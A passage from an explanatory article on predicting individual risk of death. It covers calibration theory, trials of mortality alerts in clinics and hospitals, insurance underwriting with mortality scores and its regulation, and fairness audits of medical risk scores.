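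That limit does not apply to stated risks. With a cut-off of 50%, the blood-test and scan models would flag nobody and so agree about all 10,000 patients, yet for half of them one model's stated risk would be four times the other's. This problem is especially likely in mortality forecasts, because most people's risk is far below any such cut-off.

Singh and Castillo recommend giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the competing models produces. This rule would be unsuitable for a hospital choosing whom to monitor, because it would miss patients whom only one model rates as high-risk. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest averaging many networks and referring cases to a doctor when too few of them agree. This removes much of the arbitrariness, but all the networks gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images, so agreement doesn't guarantee that a diagnosis is correct.

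### Dawid's analysis of individual risk

In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid asks what a figure like 8% could mean for one person. He distinguishes "groupist" theories, in which a probability belongs to a group, from "individualist" theories, in which it belongs to a single case. A life table is groupist because its 0.45% is a proportion of people aged 52.

Estimating one person's risk from a group requires choosing the group, and Dawid concludes that there is no entirely satisfactory way to do this. He therefore also tries the reverse, assuming that each person has a probability of dying and working out what those probabilities imply about groups. If the forecasts are right, the share who die in any large set of people chosen using only the information available beforehand should match the average forecast for that set.

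With unlimited data, this requirement leaves essentially one possible value for each person. If two sets of forecasts differ for many people, consider the group for whom one set is clearly higher. The death rate in that group cannot match both sets' average forecasts, so at least one set fails the requirement.

Dawid cautions that the value depends on an information base, meaning the facts that the forecaster may use. In the example, 20% is right given the blood test, 5% given the scan and 8% given both. He also cautions that the values are typically impossible to compute. He considers individual risk highly problematic as philosophy but still usable in practice by people who know the pitfalls. A patient who is told a risk should therefore also be told what it takes into account. Stern, for example, prefers a probability of a heart attack "given the Framingham risk factors" to a bare probability.

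### Calibration in many groups at once

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) treats the reference class problem and predictive multiplicity as leading to the same practical problem, that limited data do not settle many people's probabilities. It proposes checking two models' predictions against outcomes among the people for whom the models differ. Among the 2,500 patients with only an abnormal blood test, the blood-test model predicts 500 deaths and the scan model 125. Since 200 die, both models are wrong, and correcting either one makes it more accurate.

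If only 20 patients had this combination, one model would predict four deaths and the other would predict one. Two deaths would be compatible with either prediction. Large disagreements can therefore be resolved when they concern many people, but may persist for a rare kind of patient.

Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed in 2018, makes this systematic. The developer lists many groups, which may overlap, such as women, smokers, people over 70 and people with an abnormal scan. For every group $S$ on the list and every stated risk $r$, the death rate must be within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the stated risk:

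$$\left|\,\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \text{person in } S,\ p = r) - r\,\right| \le \varepsilon$$

An algorithm can reach this state from any starting model. It looks for a slice, meaning people from one group with one stated risk, whose observed death rate differs from that risk by more than the tolerance. It changes their stated risk to the observed rate and searches again. If the slice holds a share $m$ of the population and the gap was $g$, the correction lowers the Brier score by $mg^2$. The score cannot fall below zero, so the search must end.

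In the example, the blood-test model gives a risk of 20% to the quarter of patients with an abnormal blood test and a normal scan, of whom 8% die. Changing their risk to 8% lowers the Brier score by 0.25 × 0.12², or 0.0036. Three more corrections bring the score from 0.104 to 0.096 and leave risks of 2%, 8% and 32%. Starting from the scan model and using groups based on the blood test gives the same result, so the patient's two predicted risks, 5% and 20%, both become 8%.

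Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the listed groups. If nobody listed the genetic result, a multicalibrated model can assign an 8% risk both to people whose death rate is 2% and to people whose rate is 14%. The list can't include every combination of traits, because 20 yes-or-no traits make more than a million combinations, and checking a stated 10% risk to within two percentage points takes about 860 people in each one. A model that is multicalibrated on one hospital's records may not be calibrated at another hospital or after the next pandemic. Even where multicalibration holds, error rates can differ between groups, as the section on fairness explains.

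### Simulated deaths and randomised forecasts

Cynthia Dwork, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona proposed a related standard, outcome indistinguishability, in 2021. It compares real outcomes with simulated ones, in which each person's death or survival is decided by tossing a coin weighted to the model's stated risk. The model meets the standard if no test in a given set of statistical tests can distinguish the real outcomes from the simulated ones.

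The blood-test model would pass any test that uses only blood results. A test that also uses scans would show that 32% of the people with both abnormalities died, compared with 20% in the simulation. How strict the standard is depends on the tests and the information they can use. If they can use each person's characteristics, outcome and stated risk, the standard amounts to multicalibration. It is stricter still if they can inspect the model's code.

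Passing those tests shows that the stated risks fit the evidence as far as the tests can detect. It doesn't show that they are the real probabilities, or that real probabilities exist. Suppose an undetected flaw in an artery has already settled which of the 2,500 patients will die. Each person's chance is then either 0 or 1, but if none of the tests can pick up the flaw, a forecast of 8% for everyone still passes every test.

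Shengjia Zhao, Tengyu Ma and Stefano Ermon showed in 2020 that forecasts of numerical outcomes, such as age at death, can be calibrated for each individual if the forecaster adds randomness. Ordinary calibration requires that 90% intervals contain the true value for 90% of people, while individual calibration requires a 90% chance for each person. A randomised forecast can meet this requirement because the chance comes partly from the randomness in the forecast.

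A forecast can be individually calibrated and still tell a person nothing about when they will die. For example, a forecaster could ignore each client's health and draw a random number. Nine times out of ten, it would give a 90% interval for the age at death that runs from 0 to 150, and one time in ten it would give an interval that contains no possible age. Every client would then have exactly a 90% chance of receiving a correct interval. Zhao and colleagues therefore also train their models to be precise, which makes them somewhat less individually calibrated. Their method helps most when someone could exploit predictable errors, for example by buying insurance only where the insurer's model understates the risk. But a client who wants to know their own risk may get two different forecasts if the same model is run twice on the same records.

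## Randomised trials and use by hospitals and insurers

A forecast can be useful to a hospital without being exactly right for every patient, provided that acting on it leaves patients better off. Testing this requires an experiment in which clinicians see the forecasts for some patients and not for others, and researchers have run few of these. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched for studies of AI systems that advised clinicians about current patients in general medicine, and compared the results with usual care. They found nine studies. Six were randomised trials, and only one of those had death as its main outcome. Most trials of mortality predictions measure clinicians' actions rather than patients' deaths.

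### Prompting conversations about dying

Most people with cancer die without any record that a clinician asked about their goals for treatment, partly because oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested a remedy at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. An algorithm used patients' records to estimate their risk of dying within 180 days. Each Thursday, clinicians received a list of up to six patients with the highest risks among those due the following week, leaving out anyone whose risk was below 10%. On the morning of the visit, a text message reminded them to consider a "serious illness conversation", a structured talk about prognosis and priorities. They also received emails comparing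 their number of conversations with their colleagues'.

The trial used a stepped-wedge design and covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. All the clinics began with usual care and switched to the new system in random order, two groups every four weeks, so the researchers could compare clinics that had switched with those still waiting. Conversations took place at 3.6% of visits by high-risk patients before the switch and 15.2% afterwards. After adjustment for clinic and period, the increase was 11.6 percentage points.

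*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered 20,506 patients at the clinics over 40 weeks and found that the effect of the nudges lasted. By the end, 35.2% of the patients the algorithm had rated high-risk had died, compared with 3.4% of the others. The high-risk group made up 11% of patients and 56% of deaths. A life table could not have identified this group, since it gives a risk of only 0.9% for a whole year at age 60, the patients' average age.

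It is harder to say whether the patients benefited. Among those who died, the share who had chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Deaths in hospital, intensive care in the last month and hospice use did not change significantly. The researchers did not measure mood, distress or quality of life.

Even the fall in late chemotherapy is uncertain. The odds fell by about 30% in the raw figures but by 75% after adjustment, and the adjusted estimate is based on only 24 control patients who had such treatment. After week 16 no clinic was still waiting to start the intervention, so the later results have no simultaneous control group. The last weeks of follow-up, in March and April 2020, were also during the pandemic.

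#### The reminder or the prediction

Manz and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the emails and texts. Conversations also became more common among patients the algorithm had not flagged, so some of the gain came from reminding clinicians in general. To isolate the algorithm's contribution, researchers would have to send the same reminders about patients chosen by a simple rule, such as including everyone whose cancer has spread.

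Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, provide indirect evidence that a simple rule can achieve a lot. At 15 clinics in Tennessee, they selected 562 people with advanced cancer using a points score based on national guidelines, not a mortality model. The seven intervention clinics referred these patients to palliative care (care aimed at relieving symptoms) unless the clinician objected within 48 hours, which happened in about 10% of cases. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients in the intervention clinics had a palliative care visit, compared with 8.3% in the other clinics. Quality of life did not improve measurably, though only about half of the patients who answered the first questionnaire completed a later one.

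Adding more reminders has had little effect. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) tested two additions to the Pennsylvania clinics' algorithm and text messages, among 4,450 patients with a predicted risk of death of at least 10%. Neither emails comparing clinicians with their peers nor a short questionnaire that prepared patients for the conversation made a difference alone. With both, 14.1% of patients had a recorded conversation within six months, compared with 11.2% of those whose clinicians received only the texts, a gain that barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

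The figures in that trial also suggest that the algorithm overstated the risk. Given the median and quartiles of the predicted risks and the 10% minimum, the average must have been at least about 18%. It was probably above 20%, because such risks usually have a long upper tail. The trial recorded deaths for 17.4% of the patients. Unrecorded deaths outside the health system could explain part of the gap.

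*Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning* (Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial at Duke University, in hospital wards rather than clinics. The researchers randomised 70 physicians and notified half of them when a model put one of their patients at high risk of death. Physicians who received notifications recorded an advance care planning conversation with 34.7% of these patients, compared with 19.6% for the other physicians. When the researchers counted conversations recorded by any staff member, the figures were 52.8% and 42.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The notifications may partly have changed which staff member had the conversation.

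Two larger trials may provide clearer answers. Tundra Space's *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge*, a copy of a trial registration, describes a study of 18,884 hospital patients that was due to finish in May 2026. Its main outcome is days spent out of hospital over six months. According to Syfrah, another registry site, a trial in 48 hospitals will enrol more than 78,000 patients whose predicted risk of dying within a year is at least 70%. Both trials measure more than paperwork, but neither compares the model with a simpler way of choosing patients.

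### Trials that counted deaths

The trial that Taj and colleagues singled out took place at two hospitals in Taiwan. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, used a neural network that, like the Geisinger model, uses a heart tracing to estimate the risk of death. They randomised 15,965 patients of 39 physicians. In the alert group, physicians could see the network's report on every tracing, and they received a warning if a patient's score was above the 95th percentile of an earlier reference population. The warning included a request to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions", according to The Educated Patient, a health news site. The other patients had usual care.

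Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). With about 8,000 patients in each group, that is roughly 56 fewer deaths, or one for every 140 patients. The benefit was concentrated among the tenth or so of patients with high-risk tracings, whose hazard of death was 31% lower with the alerts. The cardiologist Eric Topol puts the reduction in this group at 7 deaths per 100 patients, which is also about 56 deaths, so these patients account for nearly the whole difference.

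Nobody knows exactly how the alerts helped. Flagged patients received more intensive care, which may explain the benefit. Deaths from heart disease in this group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but that is less than a third of the total reduction, so most of the avoided deaths had other causes. The network may have just picked out very ill people. Among higher-risk patients, its score rose with pulse and with an early warning score, both of which staff could already see.

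The result needs repeating elsewhere, because the confidence interval only just excludes no effect and several of the researchers could profit from sales of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a randomised trial of a related approach, alerts for a weakly pumping heart, which did not reduce deaths. Deaths from any cause were 4.3% with the alerts and 4.5% without, with a hazard ratio of 1.00. The alerts did not lead physicians to order more heart scans either, so there was little reason to expect fewer deaths.

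Showing doctors only a patient's predicted risk of death also seems to do little. REVEAL-HF, a trial at four Yale-affiliated centres, randomised patients hospitalised with acute heart failure and showed clinicians the estimated one-year risk of death for half of them. The Hospitalist reported that this changed none of the primary or secondary outcomes. Tariq Ahmad, who led the trial, took the result as evidence against the idea that accurate prognoses alone improve decisions, though he acknowledged that many clinicians may ignore alerts.

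The CONCERN trial had a more encouraging result. Across 60,893 hospital stays, patients whose teams had the model's scores died at a rate about 36% lower than others. The model estimates hourly risk from how often and when nurses check a patient, because nurses watch a patient more closely when something worries them, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The possibility that a model detects staff suspicion was described earlier as a reason to doubt its score, but CONCERN is designed to detect nurses' unspoken worry and pass it to the rest of the team. Taj and colleagues did not include this trial in their nine.

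Taj and colleagues did include a study of 19 American hospitals that introduced a deterioration alert one after another, in an order that was not random. Specially assigned nurses reviewed the scores remotely, and deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than in hospitals without the system. Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and what they do as on how well the model ranks patients. The Yale and Taiwanese results fit that view, although the two trials also differed in their patients.

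### How acting on a forecast distorts its accuracy

An effective alert makes the model behind it look less accurate. When a patient correctly identified as likely to die is treated and survives, the prediction is counted as a false alarm.

The Taiwanese trial shows the size of this effect. Deaths among flagged patients fell by 31%, or 7 per 100 patients, which implies that about 23% died in the control group and 16% in the alert group. A hospital that had installed the system for everyone would see only the 16% and might conclude that a model predicting 23% overstated the risk by nearly half.

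The opposite happens if a forecast leads staff to withdraw treatment. Suppose a model wrongly gives 100 intensive-care patients a 90% risk of death when only 40 would die with full treatment. If staff withdraw life support and 95 die, the forecast appears slightly too optimistic. The table uses invented numbers to compare this with a helpful alert, for a model that only sorts patients into flagged and unflagged.

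| | Helpful alert | Harmful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 |
| Deaths among the flagged if nobody acts | 200 | 40 |
| Deaths among the flagged after staff act | 100 | 95 |
| Deaths among the unflagged | 90 | 45 |
| AUC if nobody acts | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| AUC after staff act | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The helpful alert prevents 100 deaths but its AUC falls, while the harmful forecast causes 55 deaths and its AUC rises. A hospital that kept whichever model had the higher AUC in use would therefore keep the harmful forecast.

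van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this is possible in general: a model can harm a group of patients and still rank people well after a hospital adopts it. They also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after adoption, using it has changed nothing about the outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment. Good calibration after deployment is therefore weak reassurance about a model that is supposed to save lives.

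Withdrawal of treatment also affects training data. In 2001 Kyra Becker and colleagues found that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of outcome after a brain haemorrhage, and warned that withdrawing it from patients with a poor prognosis biases models built on their records. The predictions of such models partly reflect when doctors withdrew treatment from earlier patients, as well as how ill those patients were.

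Withdrawing treatment can be the right choice, because many people prefer comfort to another week in intensive care. The conversations in the cancer trials are meant to identify these people. In the trial by Takvorian and colleagues, however, 62% of the patients who answered the questionnaire said they were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. An alert could shorten lives if it led clinicians to assume that such patients preferred comfort. Counting chemotherapy only among people who died would not detect this harm, because the count leaves out everyone whom treatment kept alive.

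Parikh and colleagues found that 31.1% of patients in the intervention clinics and 32.7% in the others died within 24 weeks. This is mildly reassuring, but the trial had so few patients that the true difference could be about eight percentage points higher or lower than the observed one. In two hospital trials of automated referral to palliative care, the pooled risk of death in hospital was 13% higher with the algorithm, at the edge of statistical significance. The increase may not reflect harm, because patients who choose comfort care may die in hospital instead of after one more discharge.

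A programme at Washington University in St Louis combines an AI estimate of the risk of death with training and a personal message to the doctor (Saleska, Moore and colleagues, 2025). *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors who agreed with an alert were much more likely to refer the patient to palliative care and to change the instructions about resuscitation. But their agreement improved the forecasts only slightly, about as much as raising the alert threshold to 50% would have. Some of these patients would surely have died whatever anyone did, and the programme's records alone are not enough to identify them.

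Recalibration can undo a successful alert. In the helpful example, half as many flagged patients die as expected, so a hospital that refits the model would lower their predicted risk from 20% to 10%. If the alert threshold is 15%, the alerts would stop and no longer prevent the 100 deaths. A hospital can avoid this by keeping a randomly chosen group whose forecasts the staff don't see, and checking and refitting the model only on that group. Manz and colleagues did something similar when their algorithm listed high-risk patients, without notifying staff, in clinics still waiting for the intervention. Once there is good evidence that an alert saves lives, though, withholding it from a control group is hard to justify.

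### Life insurance without a medical exam

Insurers face a milder version of this problem, because selling someone a policy hardly affects when they die. They have reason to want better forecasts than actuarial tables provide, because two applicants in the same risk class pay the same price even if one is much healthier.

Traditionally, an insurer sent a nurse to measure an applicant's blood pressure and collect blood and urine samples, and sometimes asked for a doctor's records. The process could take weeks, and some applicants gave up. In accelerated underwriting, the insurer uses the application form and electronic data to decide within minutes or days whether it can skip the exam. Applicants who don't qualify usually go through the ordinary process instead of being refused. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate, includes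 predictive models and non-medical data in its description of accelerated underwriting.

Mortality scores summarise such data in one number. Developers link the records of past applicants or consumers to deaths and fit a model to predict the death rate, often relative to a standard table. Each source of data has its own logic:

- **Prescriptions** reveal diagnoses that an applicant forgot or left out. Insulin indicates diabetes, and the dose and the gaps between refills suggest how severe it is and how well the person manages it.
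- **Credit records** contain late payments, debts and the age of accounts. Illness can cause missed payments, and poverty is associated with both missed payments and earlier death.
- **Public records** include addresses, property, bankruptcies, court judgments and driving offences.

Credit and public records predict death only indirectly, so they may be proxies for race, a question covered in the section on fairness.

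A risk score can be worth money even if it doesn't predict anyone's date of death. Under the Gompertz law, as shown earlier, a doubled hazard explains only 7% of the variance in lifespan, but it means an insurer faces twice the claims in any year, so cover costs roughly twice as much.

### The actual-to-expected ratio

Insurers test a score with the ratio of actual to expected deaths (A/E). The expected number comes from a mortality table that already reflects age, sex, smoking and time since the policy began, so the ratio shows what the score adds to these. Suppose an insurer sorts its policyholders by score into four bands, each with 100 expected deaths under the 2015 industry table. The interval in the last column allows for chance in the number of deaths.

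| Score band | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | A/E | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 100 | 60 | 60% | 45% to 75% |
| Second | 100 | 80 | 80% | 62% to 98% |
| Third | 100 | 100 | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| Highest risk | 100 | 160 | 160% | 135% to 185% |
| All | 400 | 400 | 100% | 90% to 110% |

The table is exactly right overall, but the highest band has 2.7 times the death rate of the lowest. If the bands hold equal numbers of people with the same table risk, the score's AUC is only about 0.60. Most hospital models have a much higher AUC, but a score that adds this much to an actuarial table is commercially valuable. If a competitor uses the score to offer the lowest band a cheaper policy and everyone in that band switches, the insurer has 340 deaths against 300 expected from its table, an A/E of 113%. If the second band also switches, the ratio rises to 130%. The insurer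 then loses money on premiums that were adequate before the lower-risk customers left.

At least one published study has compared machine learning with human underwriters. In 2019 Marc Maier and colleagues at the US insurer MassMutual reported that their machine learning score, built on data from the company's past applicants, outperformed traditional underwriting by 6% on the basis of claims. The company was assessing its own product. The gain is much smaller than those in earlier sections, where models were compared with predictions based on age and sex, as one would expect because underwriters also have blood test results.

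Skipping the exam costs something as well. Actuaries call the resulting extra deaths mortality slippage, and they can estimate it long before anyone dies by giving the full exam to a random sample of applicants who would have qualified to skip it. Suppose that of 1,000 such applicants whom the model placed in the best class, the exam confirms 900, moves 70 to a class with 1.5 times the death rate and finds 30, perhaps undeclared smokers, with three times the rate. The death rate of the whole group is

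$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.07 \times 1.5 + 0.03 \times 3 = 1.095$$

times that of the best class, so the insurer should plan for an A/E of about 110% if its prices assume 100%.

Waiting for claims would take much longer. To have even a 50% chance of detecting a 9.5% excess in deaths at the usual 95% confidence level, the insurer would need about 430 expected deaths, or 430,000 policy-years at one death per 1,000 policies a year. Over a term policy with a 3% chance of a claim, the excess costs about $285 for every $100,000 insured, before interest. An exam costs about the same whatever the size of the policy, so skipping it makes most sense for small policies, and many insurers cap the amount they will sell without one.

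The ratio also can't show an insurer whether a score led it to reject healthy people, because the insurer sees the deaths of people it covered but not those of applicants it turned away. Once applicants learn that nobody will test their urine for nicotine, more smokers may claim not to smoke, and a score developed on people who expected a test will then understate the risk.

### Rules for insurers' models

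US insurance law has long allowed prices to differ with expected mortality. The NAIC's model act on unfair trade practices, which states have widely adopted, forbids charging different life insurance rates to people "of the same class and equal expectation of life". A mortality score makes that phrase ambiguous, because two people with the same expectation of life in a table may have different ones under the score, and another company's score may give different results again.

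Colorado has gone furthest in regulating the data and models themselves. On 21 September 2023, its insurance regulator adopted a rule under a 2021 state law to prevent unfair racial discrimination by life insurers that use external consumer data, or algorithms based on them. The rule took effect on 14 November 2023. Life insurers had to report on progress by 1 June 2024 and attest to full compliance by 1 December 2024 and each year after, according to JD Supra (2023), a legal news service.

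External consumer data supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors, and the Casualty Actuarial Society gives credit scores and shopping patterns as examples. Insurers that use such data need a governance and risk management system that their boards oversee. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended these duties to car and health insurers from 15 October 2025, with full compliance due by 1 July 2026. The rule covers how a company supervises its models but sets no standard for how accurately the models must predict death. According to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), insurers were still waiting in September 2025 for guidance on the statistical tests they would have to run.

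Other American rules are less detailed. In December 2023 the NAIC issued a model bulletin that asks insurers to keep a written programme for governing and testing their AI systems, and more than 20 states have adopted it. New York's regulator told insurers in July 2024 not to use outside data or AI in underwriting or pricing unless they can show that the result does not unfairly discriminate. If an insurer refuses someone or charges them more because of a credit report, federal law requires it to tell them.

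The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. The requirements for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the category that includes insurance. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes delays for both developers and users of such systems, so European insurers do not yet have to meet these requirements.

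Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, developers will have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, allow for human oversight and state their system's accuracy in its instructions. Insurers will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using such a system. The Act doesn't specify which measure of accuracy developers must report or what baseline they must compare it with, so an AUC from a group aged 20 to 90 might satisfy it. Pricing from a published life table alone would fall outside these rules, because a table is not an AI system.

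An older EU rule limits even the use of life tables in pricing. Following a 2011 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, insurers have not been allowed since 21 December 2012 to charge men and women different prices for the same new policy. A life insurer can still use sex to estimate its total claims, but it cannot charge women less because their risk of death is lower.

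## Audits of fairness

Fairness audits mostly check whether predictions are worse for some groups than for others. The European ban on pricing life insurance by sex addresses a different issue, the use of information that does predict death. A group may score poorly in an audit because the model ranks its members badly, which calls for better information about them. The model may also rank them well but predict risks that are too high or too low, which recalibration can correct. Or the group may be so small that its score is mostly due to chance.

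### Groups whose deaths are harder to predict

In the Health and Retirement Study, Badolato and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate for men, Black Americans and people with little schooling. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research reports that these gaps persisted whichever model the researchers used.

The study scored each group by Brier score and AUC. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast gets a worse Brier score in a group with more deaths. Men die at higher rates than women of the same age, which explains part of their worse Brier score. Their lower AUC is better evidence of poorer ranking, although a narrower range of ages within a group would also lower it.

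Breen and Seltzer found a similar pattern among men born in 1910. Their models explained a smaller share of the variation in lifespan for Black men and for men with low incomes or little schooling. The groups were large, so small samples are an unlikely cause. Breen and Seltzer conclude that the most disadvantaged men had shorter and more uncertain lives.

Another explanation is that the predictors varied less within these groups. Education, one of the two most useful predictors, can explain almost nothing among men who all left school early, and the same is true of income among men who all earned little. The numbers being compared are also very small, since the models explained only 1.3% of the variation among all the men.

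Savcisens and colleagues calculated life2vec's corrected correlation score separately by sex, age and birthplace. Scores were similar for men and women, lower at older ages, and much lower for people born outside Denmark than for those born there. The researchers suggest that the birthplace gap might come from the small number of foreign-born people in the data.

That is plausible, but the score cannot show it, because a lower death rate also lowers the correlation. The registers also contain nothing about the jobs and illnesses people had before they moved to Denmark, which could make the model rank them less well. To separate these explanations, we would need a measure of ranking for each group, which the supplement does not give. The lower scores at older ages are easier to interpret, because more deaths would normally raise the correlation. The model probably separated older people who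 died from survivors less well, at least at the researchers' 50% cut-off.

Thin data is a clearer problem for the Boston face model. Haugg and colleagues tested it on a group that was 87.6% White, 4.9% Black (about 190 patients) and 3.1% Asian (about 120 patients). After adjustment for diagnosis and other factors, each rise of 0.1 in the survival score was associated with a death rate 18% higher among White patients, 27% higher among Black patients and 29% higher among Asian patients. These figures give no sign that the score works less well for Black or Asian patients. For Hispanic patients the estimate was a fivefold increase, with a 95% interval from a 7% decrease to a thirtyfold increase, which is too imprecise to judge how well the score works for them.

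The gap between a patient's real age and the age a model estimated from their face separated patients with good and poor survival better among White and Asian patients than among Black and Hispanic ones. The model judged 33% of patients in Boston to look at least five years older than they were, compared with 47% in the Netherlands. The Dutch patients may have been less healthy, or the clinic may have used a different camera or lighting. Either way, a rule that flags anyone who looks at least five years older than they are would flag a much larger share of patients in the Netherlands than in Boston.

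The survival model's developers drew mainly on White patients from the Boston area. A Chinese news report, 胡 (2026), *只看一张脸，AI给出高风险“死亡名单”，90天后应验了一半*, gives this as one reason the model is not ready for clinical use. More varied training photographs do not by themselves establish that a model is fair across races. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy* used a face-age model whose training images were about 45% White, but nearly all the study's lung-cancer patients came from one largely White group, so it could not rule out differences by race. Mass General Brigham says its team is now testing how race affects the results.

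### How missing records hide illness

Savcisens and colleagues also found that life2vec's accuracy depended on how much contact a person had with the health system. A model that learns from diagnoses cannot distinguish a healthy person from a sick one who has not seen a doctor.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a serious disease. In each group, 20 of the people with the disease die within the prediction horizon, as do 18 of the other 900. Doctors have diagnosed 90 of the sick people in the first group but only 50 in the second. A model trained on the first group would assign a 20% risk of death to people with the diagnosis and 2.2% to people without it.

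| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a recorded diagnosis | 90 | 50 |
| Deaths among them | 18 | 10 |
| Deaths among people without a diagnosis | 20 | 28 |
| Deaths the model predicts | 38 | 31 |
| Actual deaths | 38 | 38 |
| Share of deaths among people the model rates high-risk | 47% | 26% |

The model is perfectly calibrated for the first group. In the second, it predicts about a fifth too few deaths and misses far more of the people who die, so the missing records both bias the predicted risks and make the model worse at ranking people by risk. Recalibrating the model for the second group would correct the predicted total but would not identify the 50 undiagnosed people.

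### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known case of bias in a health algorithm arose from the choice of outcome to predict. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. An estimate from that year put the number of people covered by such tools at about 200 million annually. The score predicted each patient's future cost, which was used as a measure of need. Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, so at any given score they were sicker. An audit comparing the score with actual costs would have found little wrong, because the score was roughly calibrated for cost in both groups.

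Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-audited the score using 48,784 patient-years of synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35, almost exactly the observed 1.36, because errors for different groups cancelled out. The prediction was 0.78 conditions too low for patients with high blood pressure and a long medical history, who made up a third of the records, and too high for healthier patients.

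The score understated the number of conditions Black patients had by 0.65 more than it did for White patients. Part of the gap arose because 49% of Black patients' records, compared with 33% of White patients', fell in the sickest third, where the score was too low for both groups. Within that third, the score still understated the number by 0.61 more for Black patients, so a correction aimed only at the sickest patients would have left a racial gap.

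Changing the predicted outcome helped much more. Modenesi and colleagues trained two models of the same type, one to predict cost and the other to predict the number of conditions. The gap between Black and White patients was about 0.60 conditions with the cost model and 0.13 with the conditions model. The cost model also overstated women's conditions relative to men's by 0.73, which an audit of race alone would have missed. The conditions model showed no such difference. The data were synthetic and may not match the original patients.

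Death is a better outcome to train on than cost, because deaths enter the records whether or not the person could afford care. But if hospitals treated some patients worse in the past, more of them died, and a model trained on those deaths will predict a high risk for similar patients even after their care improves. Risk of death, like cost, is also only a stand-in when a hospital uses it to decide who needs help, because someone with severe arthritis or depression may need a great deal of help but be in little danger of dying.

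### Intensive-care scores and race

The largest audit of bedside scores found that predicted risks were biased across ethnic groups, with almost no difference in how well the scores ranked patients. In *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021) analysed 166,751 American patients in two databases. They tested APACHE IVa, a later version of the APACHE score, and OASIS, a simpler score based on ten measurements. The ratio in the table is actual deaths divided by predicted deaths, the same check that actuaries use.

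| Group | APACHE IVa: AUC | APACHE IVa: actual/predicted deaths | OASIS: AUC | OASIS: actual/predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.86 | 76% | 0.76 | 81% |
| Asian | 0.86 | 77% | 0.77 | 95% |
| Hispanic | 0.89 | 73% | 0.76 | 64% |
| Black | 0.87 | 67% | 0.75 | 68% |

Both scores predicted too many deaths in every group, possibly because of drift, as care has improved since their developers collected the data. Drift should affect all groups about equally, but APACHE IVa's risks were about 32% too high for White patients and 49% too high for Black patients. Lowering everyone's risk by the same proportion would correct the total but leave Black patients' risks about 13% too high relative to White patients'.

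Sarkar and colleagues doubt that Black and Hispanic patients received better care. They suggest that long-standing conditions raise the scores as if they were sudden illness. A patient with chronic kidney disease has abnormal blood tests even when stable, so the same result reflects a smaller change than it would in someone whose kidneys were recently healthy. The Black and Hispanic patients were also younger on average.

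The error matters most when hospitals use a score to decide who gets treatment. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several American states drew up plans, called crisis standards of care, for rationing ventilators partly by SOFA score. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) found that among 95,549 intensive-care patients, Black patients died less often than White patients with the same score, and that the plans therefore gave Black patients too low a priority. A biased score also distorts comparisons between hospitals. Because the score predicts too many deaths among Black patients, a unit that treats mostly Black patients would appear to save more lives than it does.

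#### Adding age to the score

SOFA leaves out age, and *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* tests whether adding it reduces the racial differences. These are the death rates for patients on life support in the validation data:

| Group | Observed | Predicted by SOFA | Predicted by SOFA and age |
|---|---|---|---|
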